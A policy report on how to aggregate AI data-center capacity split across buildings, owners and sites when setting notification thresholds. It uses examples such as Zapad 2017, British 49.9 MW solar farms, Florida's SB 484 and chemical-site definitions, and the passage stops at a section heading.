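# How to count AI computing capacity that is split across buildings, owners and sites when setting notification thresholds

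## What a notification threshold counts and how a project comes to be split

An artificial intelligence (AI) data center houses the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, along with the chips' power supply, cooling and networks. A notification threshold is the size at or above which somebody must report such a facility, planned or already running, to an authority. Whoever drafts a threshold must choose both a number and the unit it applies to. Suppose the number is 100 megawatts (MW) and a developer puts up four neighbouring buildings of 30 MW each. No report is due if the unit is the building, but one is due if the unit is the whole group, which counts as a single facility of 120 MW.

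Splitting means dividing capacity, intentionally or not, into counted parts that each fall below the threshold. An aggregation rule specifies which parts to add together before comparing the total with the threshold.

### What advance notice is for

An authority that wants to check how companies or states use AI chips must first know where the chips are. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking into two jobs, confirming that declared uses of computing are what the operator claims and ruling out undeclared uses, in hidden data centers or in large scattered collections of chips. A register of notified facilities helps with both. Inspectors can visit the facilities on it, and if satellite images show a large facility that isn't on it, they have an immediate reason to ask questions.

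The notice has to come early because the activity of interest may last only months. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working for multiple months. If an authority learns of a site six months after the chips start up, a training run, the computation that produces a model, may already be over. A notice at the permit stage leaves time to arrange access.

A notification threshold is meant to exempt facilities that fall below it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would exempt facilities that can't support a large training run, and perhaps those with only a small number of AI chips. Exempting small facilities is reasonable as long as they can't be used together for a large run. But developers can train one model on chips in several data centers, and Scher and Thiergart warn that facilities with,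 say, 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. A verifier might then have to monitor even fairly small sites.

They also conclude that authorities should track the chips first and the data centers second, because few firms make the chips and secret data centers may be hard to find. This counts against relying on facility notices alone. The adversary they consider is a well-resourced state that cheats on a treaty, which is a harder case than a domestic developer with a building permit. Even if authorities track chips, someone still has to decide which ones to count together.

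### Buildings, campuses, clusters and the firms behind them

A building is one structure. A campus is a group of data-center buildings on the same or adjoining land, whoever owns them. A cluster is a set of AI chips connected so they can work on one computing job. It may occupy part of a building or span several sites.

A "data center" is generally a facility that houses computers and supplies them with power and cooling, but in ordinary speech the term can mean a building, a whole campus, or the rooms that one company rents in somebody else's building. Legislators have not settled on a definition either. Of the seven data-center bills that California's governor signed on 21 September 2026, four largely share a definition and three have none, according to Mondaq's *Governor Signs Seven Data Center Bills Addressing Energy And Noise Reporting* (2026).

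One facility may involve half a dozen firms. A landowner sells or leases the ground. A developer obtains the permits and the grid connection and constructs the building, and an operator keeps its power and cooling running. Under colocation, tenants place their own computers in a building that another company runs. The chips may belong to such a tenant or to a "neocloud", a firm that specialises in renting out AI computing. The AI company that trains a model on them may own none of the land, buildings or equipment. One very large company may also fill every role.

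US export regulators have already had to consider data centers whose ownership and control are split among several parties. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, since rescinded, allowed for arrangements in which different parties own the data center, guard it, own the computers, secure their software and have access to the computing, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes.

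Notification is difficult because each party knows a different part of the project. The operator knows the megawatts, the chip owner knows the chips, and perhaps only the AI company knows which sites work on one model. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry had no details from data-center operators about their customers based in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), because nobody had required operators to disclose their customers before, confidentiality agreements bound most of them, and a colocation operator may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing. Chips also move, and Malaysia's trade minister said some parties had rented space in local data centers, imported chips and later re-exported them, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia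 Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

### How ordinary projects divide

A phase is a separately permitted, built or powered part of a larger project. A developer who wants 200 MW may get 60 MW from the utility now and the rest when a new transmission line is ready. *Data Center Outsourcing* (2026), contract advice from the law firm WilmerHale, lists the contingencies that outsourcing contracts should cover, including unfinished facilities, future power, pending permits and specialised equipment. The customer often buys a service that does not exist yet and depends on a chain of events going to plan. Building in stages is prudent under those conditions, whether or not anyone has a reporting threshold in mind.

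When adjacent buildings have different owners, the reason usually involves finance or land. A lender financing one building may want a borrower that owns nothing else, so that problems at a neighbouring building don't affect the loan. A developer with four buildings may therefore set up four companies. It may also sell a finished building to an investor to fund the next one. Unrelated firms also build next to each other to use the same substation or fibre route. On a map, a campus that one firm directs through four companies looks the same as one shared by four rivals.

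Distant sites become one project when a company links them by network and trains one model across them. It may do this because it cannot find a single place where the grid can deliver all the power it wants, or because it already has sites with power to spare. The link costs money and carries data more slowly than the wiring inside a building, so companies have a reason to concentrate chips wherever power and land allow. Scher and Thiergart therefore expected that, without restrictions on AI development, large training runs would take place in a few large data centers, and that highly distributed training would appeal to someone evading a ban. A shortage of grid power gives a developer who is not evading anything the same incentive to distribute training, so an authority cannot infer intent from the layout.

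A single project may include a campus that grows in phases, has several owners, and is connected by cable to another campus two states away.

### Measuring size: megawatts, operations and chips

Power is the easiest measure to check, because utilities meter it. But the meter records a site's total power, including cooling and other overhead, while IT power is only the part available to the computers. The ratio of total power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness (PUE). Subodha Kumar of Temple University, interviewed in TechTarget's *Regulation watch*, puts an excellent PUE at 1.1 to 1.2 and a poor one above 1.7. For 100 MW of IT power, the meter would read 120 MW at a PUE of 1.2 and 170 MW at 1.7.

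Reserved power also differs from used power. Malaysia's trade minister gave the example of a data center that reserves 100 MW and uses 50 MW. A threshold written only as "100 MW" leaves unclear whether it refers to reserved, installed or used power, and whether it includes cooling.

The other family of measures counts computing. Chips perform elementary arithmetic operations, and their speed depends on precision, meaning the number of bits that represent each value: shorter numbers go faster. The common yardstick is NVIDIA's H100 chip, which performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. One H100-equivalent is that much capacity, from whatever chip. Take a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, the figure in the since-revoked US executive order of 2023:

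10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s

At 1 kilowatt (kW) of IT power per chip, a round figure that includes the chip's share of its server, those chips need about 101 MW. At 1.3 kW they would need 131 MW. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so if the rule counts 8-bit operations, about 50,500 chips would reach the same threshold, using about 50 MW at 1 kW each. A rule that doesn't specify the precision is therefore ambiguous by a factor of two.

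Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export controls, removes most of that dispute. It is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits it performs about twice as many operations per second, so its TPP hardly changes. A threshold of 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits is equivalent to 1.6 billion TPP.

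Newer chips change how much computing a megawatt supports. If a later generation performs twice as many operations per watt, 10^20 operations per second will need about 50 MW instead of 100 MW. With each such generation, more computing can stay below a threshold set in megawatts, while a threshold set in operations per second covers smaller buildings. An owner can also double an existing building's capacity by replacing its chips, with no construction or new grid connection, so a notification duty triggered only by a building permit would not cover the change.

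An inspector also can't easily convert one measure into the other after the fact. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips in a facility from its power consumption alone. An advantage of megawatts is that a developer has to know them when it asks for a grid connection, perhaps years before anyone has chosen the chips.

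### What is in force in December 2026

No international agreement in force requires governments to notify one another of AI computing facilities. The closest the United States and China have come is a planned mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents, which was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A research institute's draft treaty on superintelligence would move clusters above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, according to MIRI's *Summary*, but it is only a proposal.

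National and state laws come closer, though they serve other purposes. California's AB 1577, one of the seven new laws, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers data centers with an electrical capacity of 10 MW or more. The owner or operator must give the local agency advance notice by disclosing energy use and noise when applying for a discretionary permit, and must report to the California Energy Commission once the site has power. The law is not specific to AI, and the items listed in National Law Review's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Data Centers* (2026) cover size, energy and water but not the number of chips. The duty falls on whoever oversees daily operations for the entire facility, regardless of who rents space in it. In the European Union, the Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centers above a certain power demand to report their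 energy performance, whether or not the sites are used for AI.

The binding rule that counts AI chips is an export control. Since 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence to send controlled chips to a data center if the sender knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. The capacity may sit in one facility or across "linked" ones, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The control does not cover a site without such customers, whatever its size. The rule also requires monthly reports on certain chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, giving the parties, destination, quantity and TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets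 Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Because those reports record deliveries, an authority would still have to work out which deliveries make up one facility.

Two other disclosure rules are only proposals. H.R. 9183, a bill in the US Congress, would require annual environmental reports from any AI facility "or connected group" above 50 MW, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their electricity use and how many AI chips subject to US export controls they import, and its government expects to table its data-center bill in 2027.

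The conversions above put the three numerical thresholds on one scale. The table assumes 1 kW of IT power per H100. It also assumes that the two thresholds given in megawatts cover the whole facility, at a PUE of 1.2.

| Text | Status | Line | What the line applies to | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | More than 12 million TPP | Computing supplied to the listed customers, from one data center or linked ones | 760 |
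| California AB 1577 | Law, in effect from 1 January 2027 | 10 MW or more | One entire data-center facility | 8,300 |
| H.R. 9183 | Bill, not passed | More than 50 MW | An AI facility or connected group | 42,000 |

The thresholds serve different purposes, which helps explain why the highest is about 55 times the lowest. The export rule concerns who gets the computing, and the other two concern power, water and the environment. A drafter who borrowed one of these numbers for AI oversight would be using a figure chosen for a different purpose, in a unit that may not suit oversight.

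## Whether projects are in fact sized or divided to fit thresholds

When crossing a size threshold brings delay, expense or disclosure, owners have a reason to stay below it. The owner of a facility just under the threshold may have built less than planned or split one project into parts. The size may also have suited the owner anyway because of the land, equipment or grid connection. Sometimes the owner has declared the facility to be smaller than it is.

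The difference between these explanations matters to a notification authority because it chose to exempt a 95 MW project, even one reduced from 110 MW, but did not choose to exempt a 190 MW project built in two halves. The available evidence comes from military exercises, solar farms and the backup generators of data centers. It shows much more clearly that people respond to a threshold than how they respond.

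### Zapad 2017 and the Vienna Document

Under the Vienna Document, the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia and Belarus, notify one another of large military exercises so that nobody mistakes a drill for an attack. The OSCE traces the practice to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which required notice of exercises with 25,000 or more personnel. The threshold for notice has since fallen to 9,000 troops, and governments must allow observation at 13,000, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012). Notice is due six weeks ahead, and the commitment is political, not a treaty obligation, as The Strategist's *Zapad 2017* points out. Observation is a heavier burden than notice. It includes briefings on the scenario, conversations with individual soldiers and flights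 over the exercise, according to War on the Rocks.

In September 2017 Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise called Zapad. According to NATO (2017), the Russian defence ministry announced 12,700 troops, 10,200 in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. That total is 300 below the observation threshold of 13,000.

Infotel (2017) reported that Lieutenant General Ben Hodges, who commanded the US Army in Europe, said the two countries "broke it up into all these little exercises" to keep observers away. He thought the drills were all connected and guessed that more than 40,000 service members took part, which would be over three times the observation threshold.

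Belarus had formally notified the OSCE of 12,700 troops. The Russian ministry stood by that figure and called the drills "strictly defensive", according to Pulse Nigeria's *More than 40,000 troops in joint military drill, US general says*. Russia held other exercises on its own territory at the same time but did not notify the OSCE of them because it regarded them as domestic and outside the Vienna Document, according to Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope*. Oxford Analytica adds that the highest Western totals usually included security agency staff and civilian officials as well as soldiers.

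The two sides disagreed partly about facts and partly about which troops to add together. Both could accept that several exercises ran at once, but Hodges counted them together because he saw them as parts of one government-wide effort, while Russia counted only the exercise named Zapad. Even an observer who knew the exact number of troops at every location would have needed a rule for which troops to count together to say whether the total passed 13,000.

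Independent analysts did not agree on either account. Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) criticised Western commentators for repeating a figure of 100,000 troops and argued that Russia had kept the drills small and contained. The Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* also found 100,000 exaggerated, but rejected as false the official claim that fewer than 13,000 troops took part. An analysis for the Carnegie Endowment described misreporting troop numbers as an established Russian way of evading the Vienna Document, and warned that an obsession with the totals could hide more significant aspects of the exercise.

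Earlier exercises make coincidence hard to believe. According to *Zapad-2017*, from the British defence institute RUSI, Russia announced 8,000 troops for its Kavkaz exercise of 2008, and official Russian sources later gave the number as 15,000. Under today's thresholds, 8,000 troops would require no notice, while 15,000 would require observers. For Kavkaz-2016 Russia announced 12,500 troops, again just under 13,000, and RUSI gives the later total as 222,000. A jump that large may partly reflect a different way of counting. RUSI also calls it a standard Russian trick to deny that separate exercises belong to one plan.

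The record therefore supports the view that Russia chose its declared numbers with the observation threshold in mind. The evidence that Zapad 2017 was really one exercise of more than 13,000 troops is weaker, because Hodges was guessing and the people who could have counted the troops were not invited. The declared 12,700 was well above the 9,000 at which notice is due, so the dispute was about the higher threshold, which would have let foreign observers in. An AI notification rule may lead to the same behaviour if a notice automatically triggers an inspection.

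### British solar farms at 49.9 MW

Until the end of 2025, a developer who wanted to build a solar farm of more than 50 MW in England had to apply to central government, under a procedure for "nationally significant infrastructure projects". Developers of smaller farms applied to the local council, which was generally quicker and cheaper.

The trade association Solar Energy UK counted 174 English projects at 49.9 MW, built or in the pipeline, and none proposed between 50 MW and 99.9 MW (*Solar industry welcomes English planning reforms*, 2024). IPE Real Assets looked at 1,844 ground-mounted solar projects that had won permission or were awaiting a decision between 2010 and 2024. Only 12 exceeded 50 MW, and the smallest of those was 138 MW. Developers seem to have stayed below the 50 MW threshold or gone far above it, since the national procedure was not worth its cost for a project that only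 just qualified.

Solar Energy UK represents companies that gained from a higher limit, but the government reached the same conclusion. A minister told the House of Lords that many projects were "artificially capping their capacity" just below 50 MW (Hansard, *Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generation) Order 2025*, 2025). In the same debate, a peer said he asked the owners of every solar farm he visited about its capacity, and they would answer 49.5 MW. An official review of the government's impact assessment judged the evidence of the problem sufficient (Regulatory Policy Committee, *The Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generating Stations) Order 2025*, 2025).

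Convenience alone can't explain why 174 projects have the same capacity to one decimal place, because fields and grid connections come in many sizes. Most of the evidence suggests that developers built smaller projects rather than splitting larger ones. The minister complained that capping projects used sites and grid connections inefficiently, which would make little sense if developers had usually filled the same land with two projects instead of one.

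Some developers may have sized or divided projects to fit thresholds. In 2022 Newark and Sherwood District Council received applications for two solar farms of 49.9 MW each on adjoining land. The applicants were different companies with the same address, agent and landowner. Together the farms would have had 99.8 MW, and the council asked the Planning Inspectorate, the national body that handles applications for the largest projects, whether to treat them separately.

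The Planning Inspectorate's *Advice to Newark and Sherwood District Council* (2022) lists facts that would help to decide which procedure applied to the two solar farms. The developer asserted that the farms would operate independently, which the Inspectorate considered relevant. It thought it might also matter whether they shared a grid connection or a capacity agreement, whether one contractor would build both at the same time, and whether one company would operate and maintain them. People looking at the landscape would probably see a single solar park. The Inspectorate declined to say which procedure applied because only a court could settle that and it knew of no case law on the point.

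The High Court has since dealt with such a dispute, in Drayton Manor Farms v Stratford-upon-Avon District Council. It treated neighbouring solar farms as separate projects and made aggregation depend on "functional interdependence", roughly whether the farms need each other to work, according to LexisNexis' *High Court confirms neighbouring solar farms are separate projects* (2025). Two farms can count as separate under that test even if one developer planned both and chose their sizes to avoid the national procedure, so a ruling that projects are legally separate is poor evidence of why they were separated.

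The 49.9 MW figure also depends on where capacity is measured. Solar panels produce direct current (DC), which on-site equipment converts to alternating current (AC) for the grid. Local Government Lawyer's *Clarity on solar overplanting* describes another High Court case, Ross v Secretary of State for Housing, Communities and Local Government, about a solar farm that would export at most 49.9 MW. Its indicative layout had 78.54 MW of panels, so its capacity measured at the panels was 57% above the limit.

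The developer had engineering reasons for the difference. Panels produce less in a field than in a laboratory, so the project would need 56.4 MW of them to export 49.9 MW at all, according to the High Court's judgment in *Ross v SSHLCG*. A witness for the project said that even then it would reach full export for only one hour in its first year. Extra panels keep the output near the maximum for more of the day. A facility can thus grow considerably while its counted size stays at 49.9 MW, without being split or falsely declared. Similarly, under a rule that counts a data center's grid connection, replacing its chips with more efficient ones increases its computing capacity but not its counted size.

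### Backup generators at California data centers

California regulates data centers' backup generators, which are usually diesel, by size. The state's Energy Commission has authority over thermal generation of 50 MW or more. Between 50 and 100 MW, it can exempt a project from certification if it finds no substantial harm to the environment or energy resources, and the project then seeks its permits from local authorities. Above 100 MW, the full certification process applies, according to the commission's *Data Centers*. Capital & Main reports that this process involves public outreach and several evidentiary hearings.

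The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Centers in California* (2026) reports that nineteen data centers using between 50 and 100 MW have applied to the Commission for backup generation. Their average peak demand is 92 MW, but it would be about 75 MW if their sizes were spread evenly over that range. The Union of Concerned Scientists believes the exemption "partly explains" why every existing data center in the state uses less than 100 MW.

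California's 100 MW limit may partly explain the size of data-center projects there. Almost 90% of the 103 data-center agreements and applications that the Commission documented in 2025 needed 100 MW or less. That share could reflect what customers want, the limit, or both, because developers knew about the limit when they filed their applications. Roughly a tenth of projects asked for more than 100 MW despite the heavier procedure. A comparison with similar projects in states without the limit would be more informative.

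Industry lobbying is some evidence that the 100 MW limit matters, since the industry would have had little reason to seek a higher one if all its projects happened to fit under it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, an industry association, sponsored a bill to widen the exemption. The bill first proposed a limit of 200 MW for data-center backup power, according to the California Senate's *SB 1298 analysis*, and the amended text in the California Legislature's *SB1298* lowered it to 150 MW. The limit was still 100 MW in 2026.

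It is less clear whether anyone divided a project. Twelve of the 19 large data centers are within four square miles of San Jose and Santa Clara. Some of these neighbours could be parts of one campus, or they could belong to competitors who wanted to be in Silicon Valley. Finding out would require each site's ownership, grid connections and construction history, which a list of capacities does not include.

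The California Energy Commission's entries again show how much depends on the way capacity is measured. The Commission lists the backup plant for CA3, Vantage's data center in Santa Clara, at 96 MW and exempted it from full certification, although its 44 generators of 2.75 MW each total 121 MW. It lists the plant in a 2026 application for a data center in Inyokern at 99 MW, although its 40 generators of 3 MW each total 120 MW. In both cases the listed figure is the most that the generators would supply to the data center at once, and some of the generators support redundant cooling or general building systems. The Commission publishes the number and size of the generators beside the listed capacity, so the difference is not hidden. If the rule had added up the generators' ratings, both plants would have needed full certification.

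This evidence concerns generators. It doesn't show that companies size their grid demand to fit a utility's or state's limit on large loads, although a developer facing such a limit would have a similar incentive.

### What a cluster below a limit can prove

Suppose the threshold is 100 MW. Ten developers want to build 120 MW each, and ten others want to build 200 MW each. The first ten cut their projects to 99 MW, and the others each divide theirs into two facilities of 99 MW. The authority now sees 30 facilities of 99 MW and none larger. The cluster is strong evidence that the threshold changed what developers built, but the authority can't tell from the sizes alone which 20 facilities are halves of divided projects.

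Other data could help distinguish developers who build smaller from those who split their projects. In the example, building smaller reduces the combined capacity of the ten 120 MW projects by 210 MW, while splitting reduces 2,000 MW by only 20 MW. The halves of a split project are also likely to share an owner, a landowner, a substation, a network link or some other connection, depending on how the developer divided it. An authority that maps the facilities just below its limit and looks for such connections will get a shorter list of candidates, but it will still need to examine each one individually.

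The gap in project sizes above the limit is also evidence of how developers respond to it. If developers only trimmed their projects, the missing sizes would be slightly above the limit, because few developers who want 200 MW will settle for 99 MW. Splitting can also remove projects at two or three times the limit. In Britain there were no projects between 50 MW and 138 MW, which could result from trimming, splitting, or developers enlarging their projects to make the national procedure worthwhile.

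A change in the limit provides a better test. The threshold for English solar farms rose from 50 MW to 100 MW on 31 December 2025, according to Mills & Reeve's *Solar NSIP threshold raised to 100MW* (2026). If the old limit caused the cluster at 49.9 MW, new applications at that size should become rarer, and some may collect just under 100 MW. A fall in the number of adjacent 49.9 MW pairs would suggest that developers had split projects to avoid the old limit, since they could now submit a 99.8 MW project as one application. According to Hansard, the government's impact assessment included plans to monitor clustering below the new threshold.

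A cluster of projects just below a threshold cannot establish intent in a particular case. The owner of a 49.9 MW solar farm may have had a grid connection of exactly that size, even if most of the other 173 did not. A cluster also cannot reveal false reporting, because the data include only the sizes that owners declared. The troop numbers declared for Kavkaz-2008 looked unremarkable until later Russian sources gave figures nearly twice as high.

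The absence of a cluster proves even less, because an authority that checks only facilities between 90 and 100 MW would miss a 120 MW campus of four 30 MW buildings. Projects split for ordinary reasons are especially likely to have parts of odd sizes.

None of these cases involves a threshold for AI computing. Whether companies split AI facilities to stay below an AI-specific threshold is not yet known, and the rules are too new to have left much of a record. The US export rule on linked sites is only weeks old, and California's AB 1577 has not yet taken effect. In the older cases, crossing the threshold also brought a heavier burden than filling in a form, whether that was foreign observers, a national planning procedure or a power-plant certification. If an AI rule requires only a short notice, developers may not bother to avoid it. An authority that wants to find out should record the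 sizes, owners and locations of planned projects before its threshold takes effect, so that it has a baseline for comparing later projects.

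## Drawing the boundary of a site: building, adjoining land or whole campus

The drafter of a data-center rule must decide which buildings belong to one site. Much of the dispute over Zapad 2017 was about a similar question, which troops belonged to one exercise. Suppose two data halls, buildings filled with computers, stand on neighbouring plots and each has a peak load of 30 MW. If the notification threshold is 50 MW, a notice is due only if the halls count as one site.

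### Five units to choose from

A rule can define a site as one building, one parcel (a plot with its own entry in the land register), one grid connection, all adjoining land, or everything within a stated distance.

| Unit | Covers | Leaves out | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One building | A single large structure, whoever rents space in it | The hall next door | Building permit, floor plan, the building's meter |
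| One parcel | Every hall on one plot | Halls on the next plot | Land register |
| One grid connection | Every hall supplied through that connection | Halls with their own connection; power generated on site | The utility's wiring diagram and meter readings |
| All adjoining land | Every hall on plots that touch | Halls across a gap, unless the rule ignores the gap | Land register, map, perhaps a visit |
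| A stated distance | Every hall in range | Halls just out of range | Satellite images and an agreed measuring point |

Counting by building can miss an ordinary campus, because large projects often split their capacity among several halls. People may also disagree about what counts as one building. For example, a fire inspector might treat two halls joined by a covered corridor as a single structure, while a tax assessor treats them as two.

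Parcel boundaries are easy to check where the land register is public. But they come from old sales and inheritances, and an owner can often divide or merge plots without altering any buildings, so a site's counted size would depend on how its land is registered.

A grid connection is physical and metered, and every tenant behind the meter is included. But a large campus may have several connections, often so that one keeps working if another fails. Some campuses also generate their own power, which never passes through the utility's meter. Pennsylvania's regulator addressed on-site power in a model tariff, a template for the terms on which utilities serve large users. The tariff counts gross load, according to National Law Review's *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff for Large Load Customers*. A campus that uses 60 MW and generates 20 MW of it on site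 still counts as 60 MW.

Counting all adjoining land makes the whole campus one site. The drafter then has to decide whether a public road, a railway or a strip of someone else's land divides the campus. If a road does, two halls facing each other across a street are two sites. But if the rule ignores roads, nearly every plot adjoins another, and thirty data centers side by side in one district would count as one site even if their owners had never dealt with each other.

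A rule based on a stated distance avoids the paperwork, and an inspector can check it from overhead images, but the rule must say where to measure from. In 2016, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the distance for oil and gas sites at a quarter of a mile, measured from the centre of the equipment. Separate sites within that distance count as adjacent only if they also share equipment.

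A distance rule can give inconsistent results when buildings stand in a row. Suppose the rule counts all capacity within 1 kilometre of a hall, and three 20 MW halls stand in a line, 800 metres apart. The middle hall is within range of both others, so its total is 60 MW. Each end hall is within range of only the middle one, so its total is 40 MW. At a threshold of 50 MW, only the middle hall would need a notice. The drafter can instead count each hall as part of the same site if it is within 1 kilometre of any other hall in that site, which would make all three a single 60 MW site. Such a chain of halls could extend for many kilometres unless the rule also limited the total width of a site.

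For a first count, the best of these options seems to be adjoining land, with roads ignored and a maximum width. An inspector can apply most of this rule from a map, without relying on the company's account of its project. Grid connections are a useful second check, since a shared one is good evidence that two halls belong together.

### Florida's "single location"

Florida's SB 484, in force since 1 July 2026, sets a boundary of this kind in law. The law is meant to stop utilities from passing the cost of serving very large users on to everyone else. It applies to any user that is large enough, whether a data center or a steel mill.

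Florida Statutes' *Large load tariffs for public electric utilities* (2026) defines a "large load customer" as one with an anticipated monthly peak of at least 50 MW at "a single location". The peak is the highest 15-minute average. It includes power for cooling, so at a PUE of 1.2, 50 MW leaves about 42 MW for the computers.

A customer's loads at different locations are not added together, so a company with 40 MW in Tampa and 40 MW in Orlando is not a large load customer. The definition covers colocation tenants, because it includes everyone with "a colocation or similar agreement" at a location that reaches 50 MW. A separate clause bars a customer from splitting the load at one location among smaller connections to avoid the classification.

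The statute does not define "single location", and the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 484*, an official summary, repeats the phrase without explaining it. The legislature's stated reason for the law is the risk that a uniquely large load in one place imposes on other customers. This suggests defining a location by its grid connection, because two halls on one substation create much the same risk whether or not a fence runs between them. A lawyer could also argue for using the parcel or the street address. According to a note from FSU College of Law, the definition may matter for developers whose projects involve several entities, buildings, parcels or phases.

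The result depends on who owns the two 30 MW halls. If one company owns and runs both at one location, it has a 60 MW load and is covered. Having two grid connections makes no difference, because the definition counts the load at the location, not at each connection. The ban on separate connections applies only when the customer aims to avoid the classification. A company with a sound engineering reason for two connections could argue that the ban doesn't apply, but its load would still be 60 MW.

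If a landlord runs both halls and rents them to two tenants, the colocation sentence applies. The Capitolist (2026) reads it as covering colocated users who "collectively meet that threshold". The wording seems to make each tenant a large load customer, even one that rents a single megawatt.

The statute is harder to apply to two companies that each own one hall and have separate utility accounts. Neither customer has 50 MW. They have no colocation agreement, and it is unclear from the statute whether a contract to share a substation or a cooling plant would count as a "similar" one. The ban on separate connections applies to a customer dividing its load, and here each company has only its own. SB 484 defines control of a company, but uses the definition only to exclude foreign entities. On a literal reading, a campus of four such companies with 30 MW each would draw 120 MW but have no large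 load customer. This gap could matter a good deal, since developers often set up one company per building.

The same act, the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), uses a different definition for water permits. It defines a "large-scale data center" as a single location with a data center on site and a peak load of at least 50 MW. This definition counts load by location, while the electricity provisions count it by customer. The two halls with different owners could therefore count as 60 MW together when they apply for water, but as 30 MW each when they apply for power. The water definition is the better model for counting a campus, though "single location" is just as vague there and the water provisions have no clause against splitting.

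The water definition also counts load that doesn't come from the data center. A factory that uses 45 MW and has a 6 MW data hall on its grounds would reach 51 MW and need a hearing before getting a water permit. A rule about AI would avoid this by counting only the power supplied to computers.

When several buildings are measured together, their separate peaks can add up to more than they ever draw at once. Suppose one hall peaks at 26 MW in the afternoon and the other at 26 MW during the night. The separate peaks total 52 MW, but the two halls may never draw more than 48 MW at the same moment. Florida's wording suggests using the simultaneous peak. To check it, an inspector would need 15-minute readings from both meters, matched by time. A planned site has only a forecast, so the simplest approach is to add the halls' maximum design loads.

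The first attempt to apply the law counted the wrong kind of load. Duke Energy Florida proposed special terms for customers with at least 50 MW "of firm load", according to the Florida Public Service Commission's *Prehearing Order* (2026). Firm load is power that the utility undertakes to supply without interruption, but some customers accept occasional cuts to part of their supply. If 15 MW of the two halls' 60 MW were interruptible, their firm load would be 45 MW and Duke's terms would not apply.

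The commission's staff, Guffey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), recommended changing the limitation to firm load, among other points. In November the commission rejected the proposal, partly because it left out some customers who met the law's definition, according to WUSF's *Regulators reject Duke’s data center rate structure* (2026). The limitation to firm load is the most likely reason for that omission. Duke would also have exempted large customers already on its system at the end of 2025, but its witness had testified, in a filing by the company's lawyer, Bernier (2026), that no current customer fell under the new law. If the witness was right, Duke has not yet had to decide whether several owners on one campus share a single location.

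### Sites held together by an operator

Chemical inspectors have worked with such definitions for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens parts of the civilian chemical industry to inspection. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines a "plant site" as "the local integration of one or more plants" under "one operational control", together with their common infrastructure. The copy published by the Federation of American Scientists gives offices, repair shops and a medical centre as examples of that infrastructure.

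The two data halls form one plant site if the same operator runs both, even if two investors own them, and two sites if each hall has its own operator. Shared infrastructure, such as a substation, belongs to a site but does not merge two sites into one.

Defining a site does not by itself mean that the capacity on it is added together. For the convention's Schedule 2 chemicals, which are toxic and have limited commercial uses, a declared plant site is open to inspection when at least one of its plants has handled enough of the chemical, according to guidance from the UK government (2016). Each plant is compared with the threshold separately, and inspectors then visit the site. Under a similar rule for data centers, each of the two 30 MW halls would be compared with 50 MW separately, and neither would reach the threshold. For the lower-risk chemicals in Schedule 3, inspection depends on whether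 the total for the plant site is more than 200 tonnes a year. A drafter who defines a campus carefully but then writes "any data center above 50 MW" may accidentally apply the threshold to each hall separately, as Schedule 2 does to each plant.

The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012, which aims to prevent major accidents with dangerous substances, does add up the substances held across a site. Its unit is the "establishment", defined as "the whole location under the control of an operator", including common infrastructure. The two halls would again count as one establishment if a single operator controlled both, and as two if each had its own operator.

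The directive also has a way of adding unlike things. Each dangerous substance has its own threshold, and the operator divides the quantity present by that threshold and adds up the fractions:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity on site and Q is the threshold for the substance. The lower thresholds are 10 tonnes for chlorine and 50 tonnes for anhydrous ammonia. An establishment with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below both, but its q/Q ratios add up to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the directive applies. The operator calculates the sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards.

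Data-center authorities could add fractions of a threshold in the same way when they know the power of one hall and the chip count of another. Suppose the threshold is 50 MW or 40,000 H100-equivalents, which are roughly the same capacity at 1 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.2. The first hall is still at the permit stage, and authorities know only its planned power of 30 MW, which is 0.6 of the threshold. The second is running and has declared 20,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.5 of the threshold. The total is 1.1, so the site needs a notice. Authorities would have to count each hall only once and keep the two thresholds equivalent as chips improve.

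### Shared services and nearness

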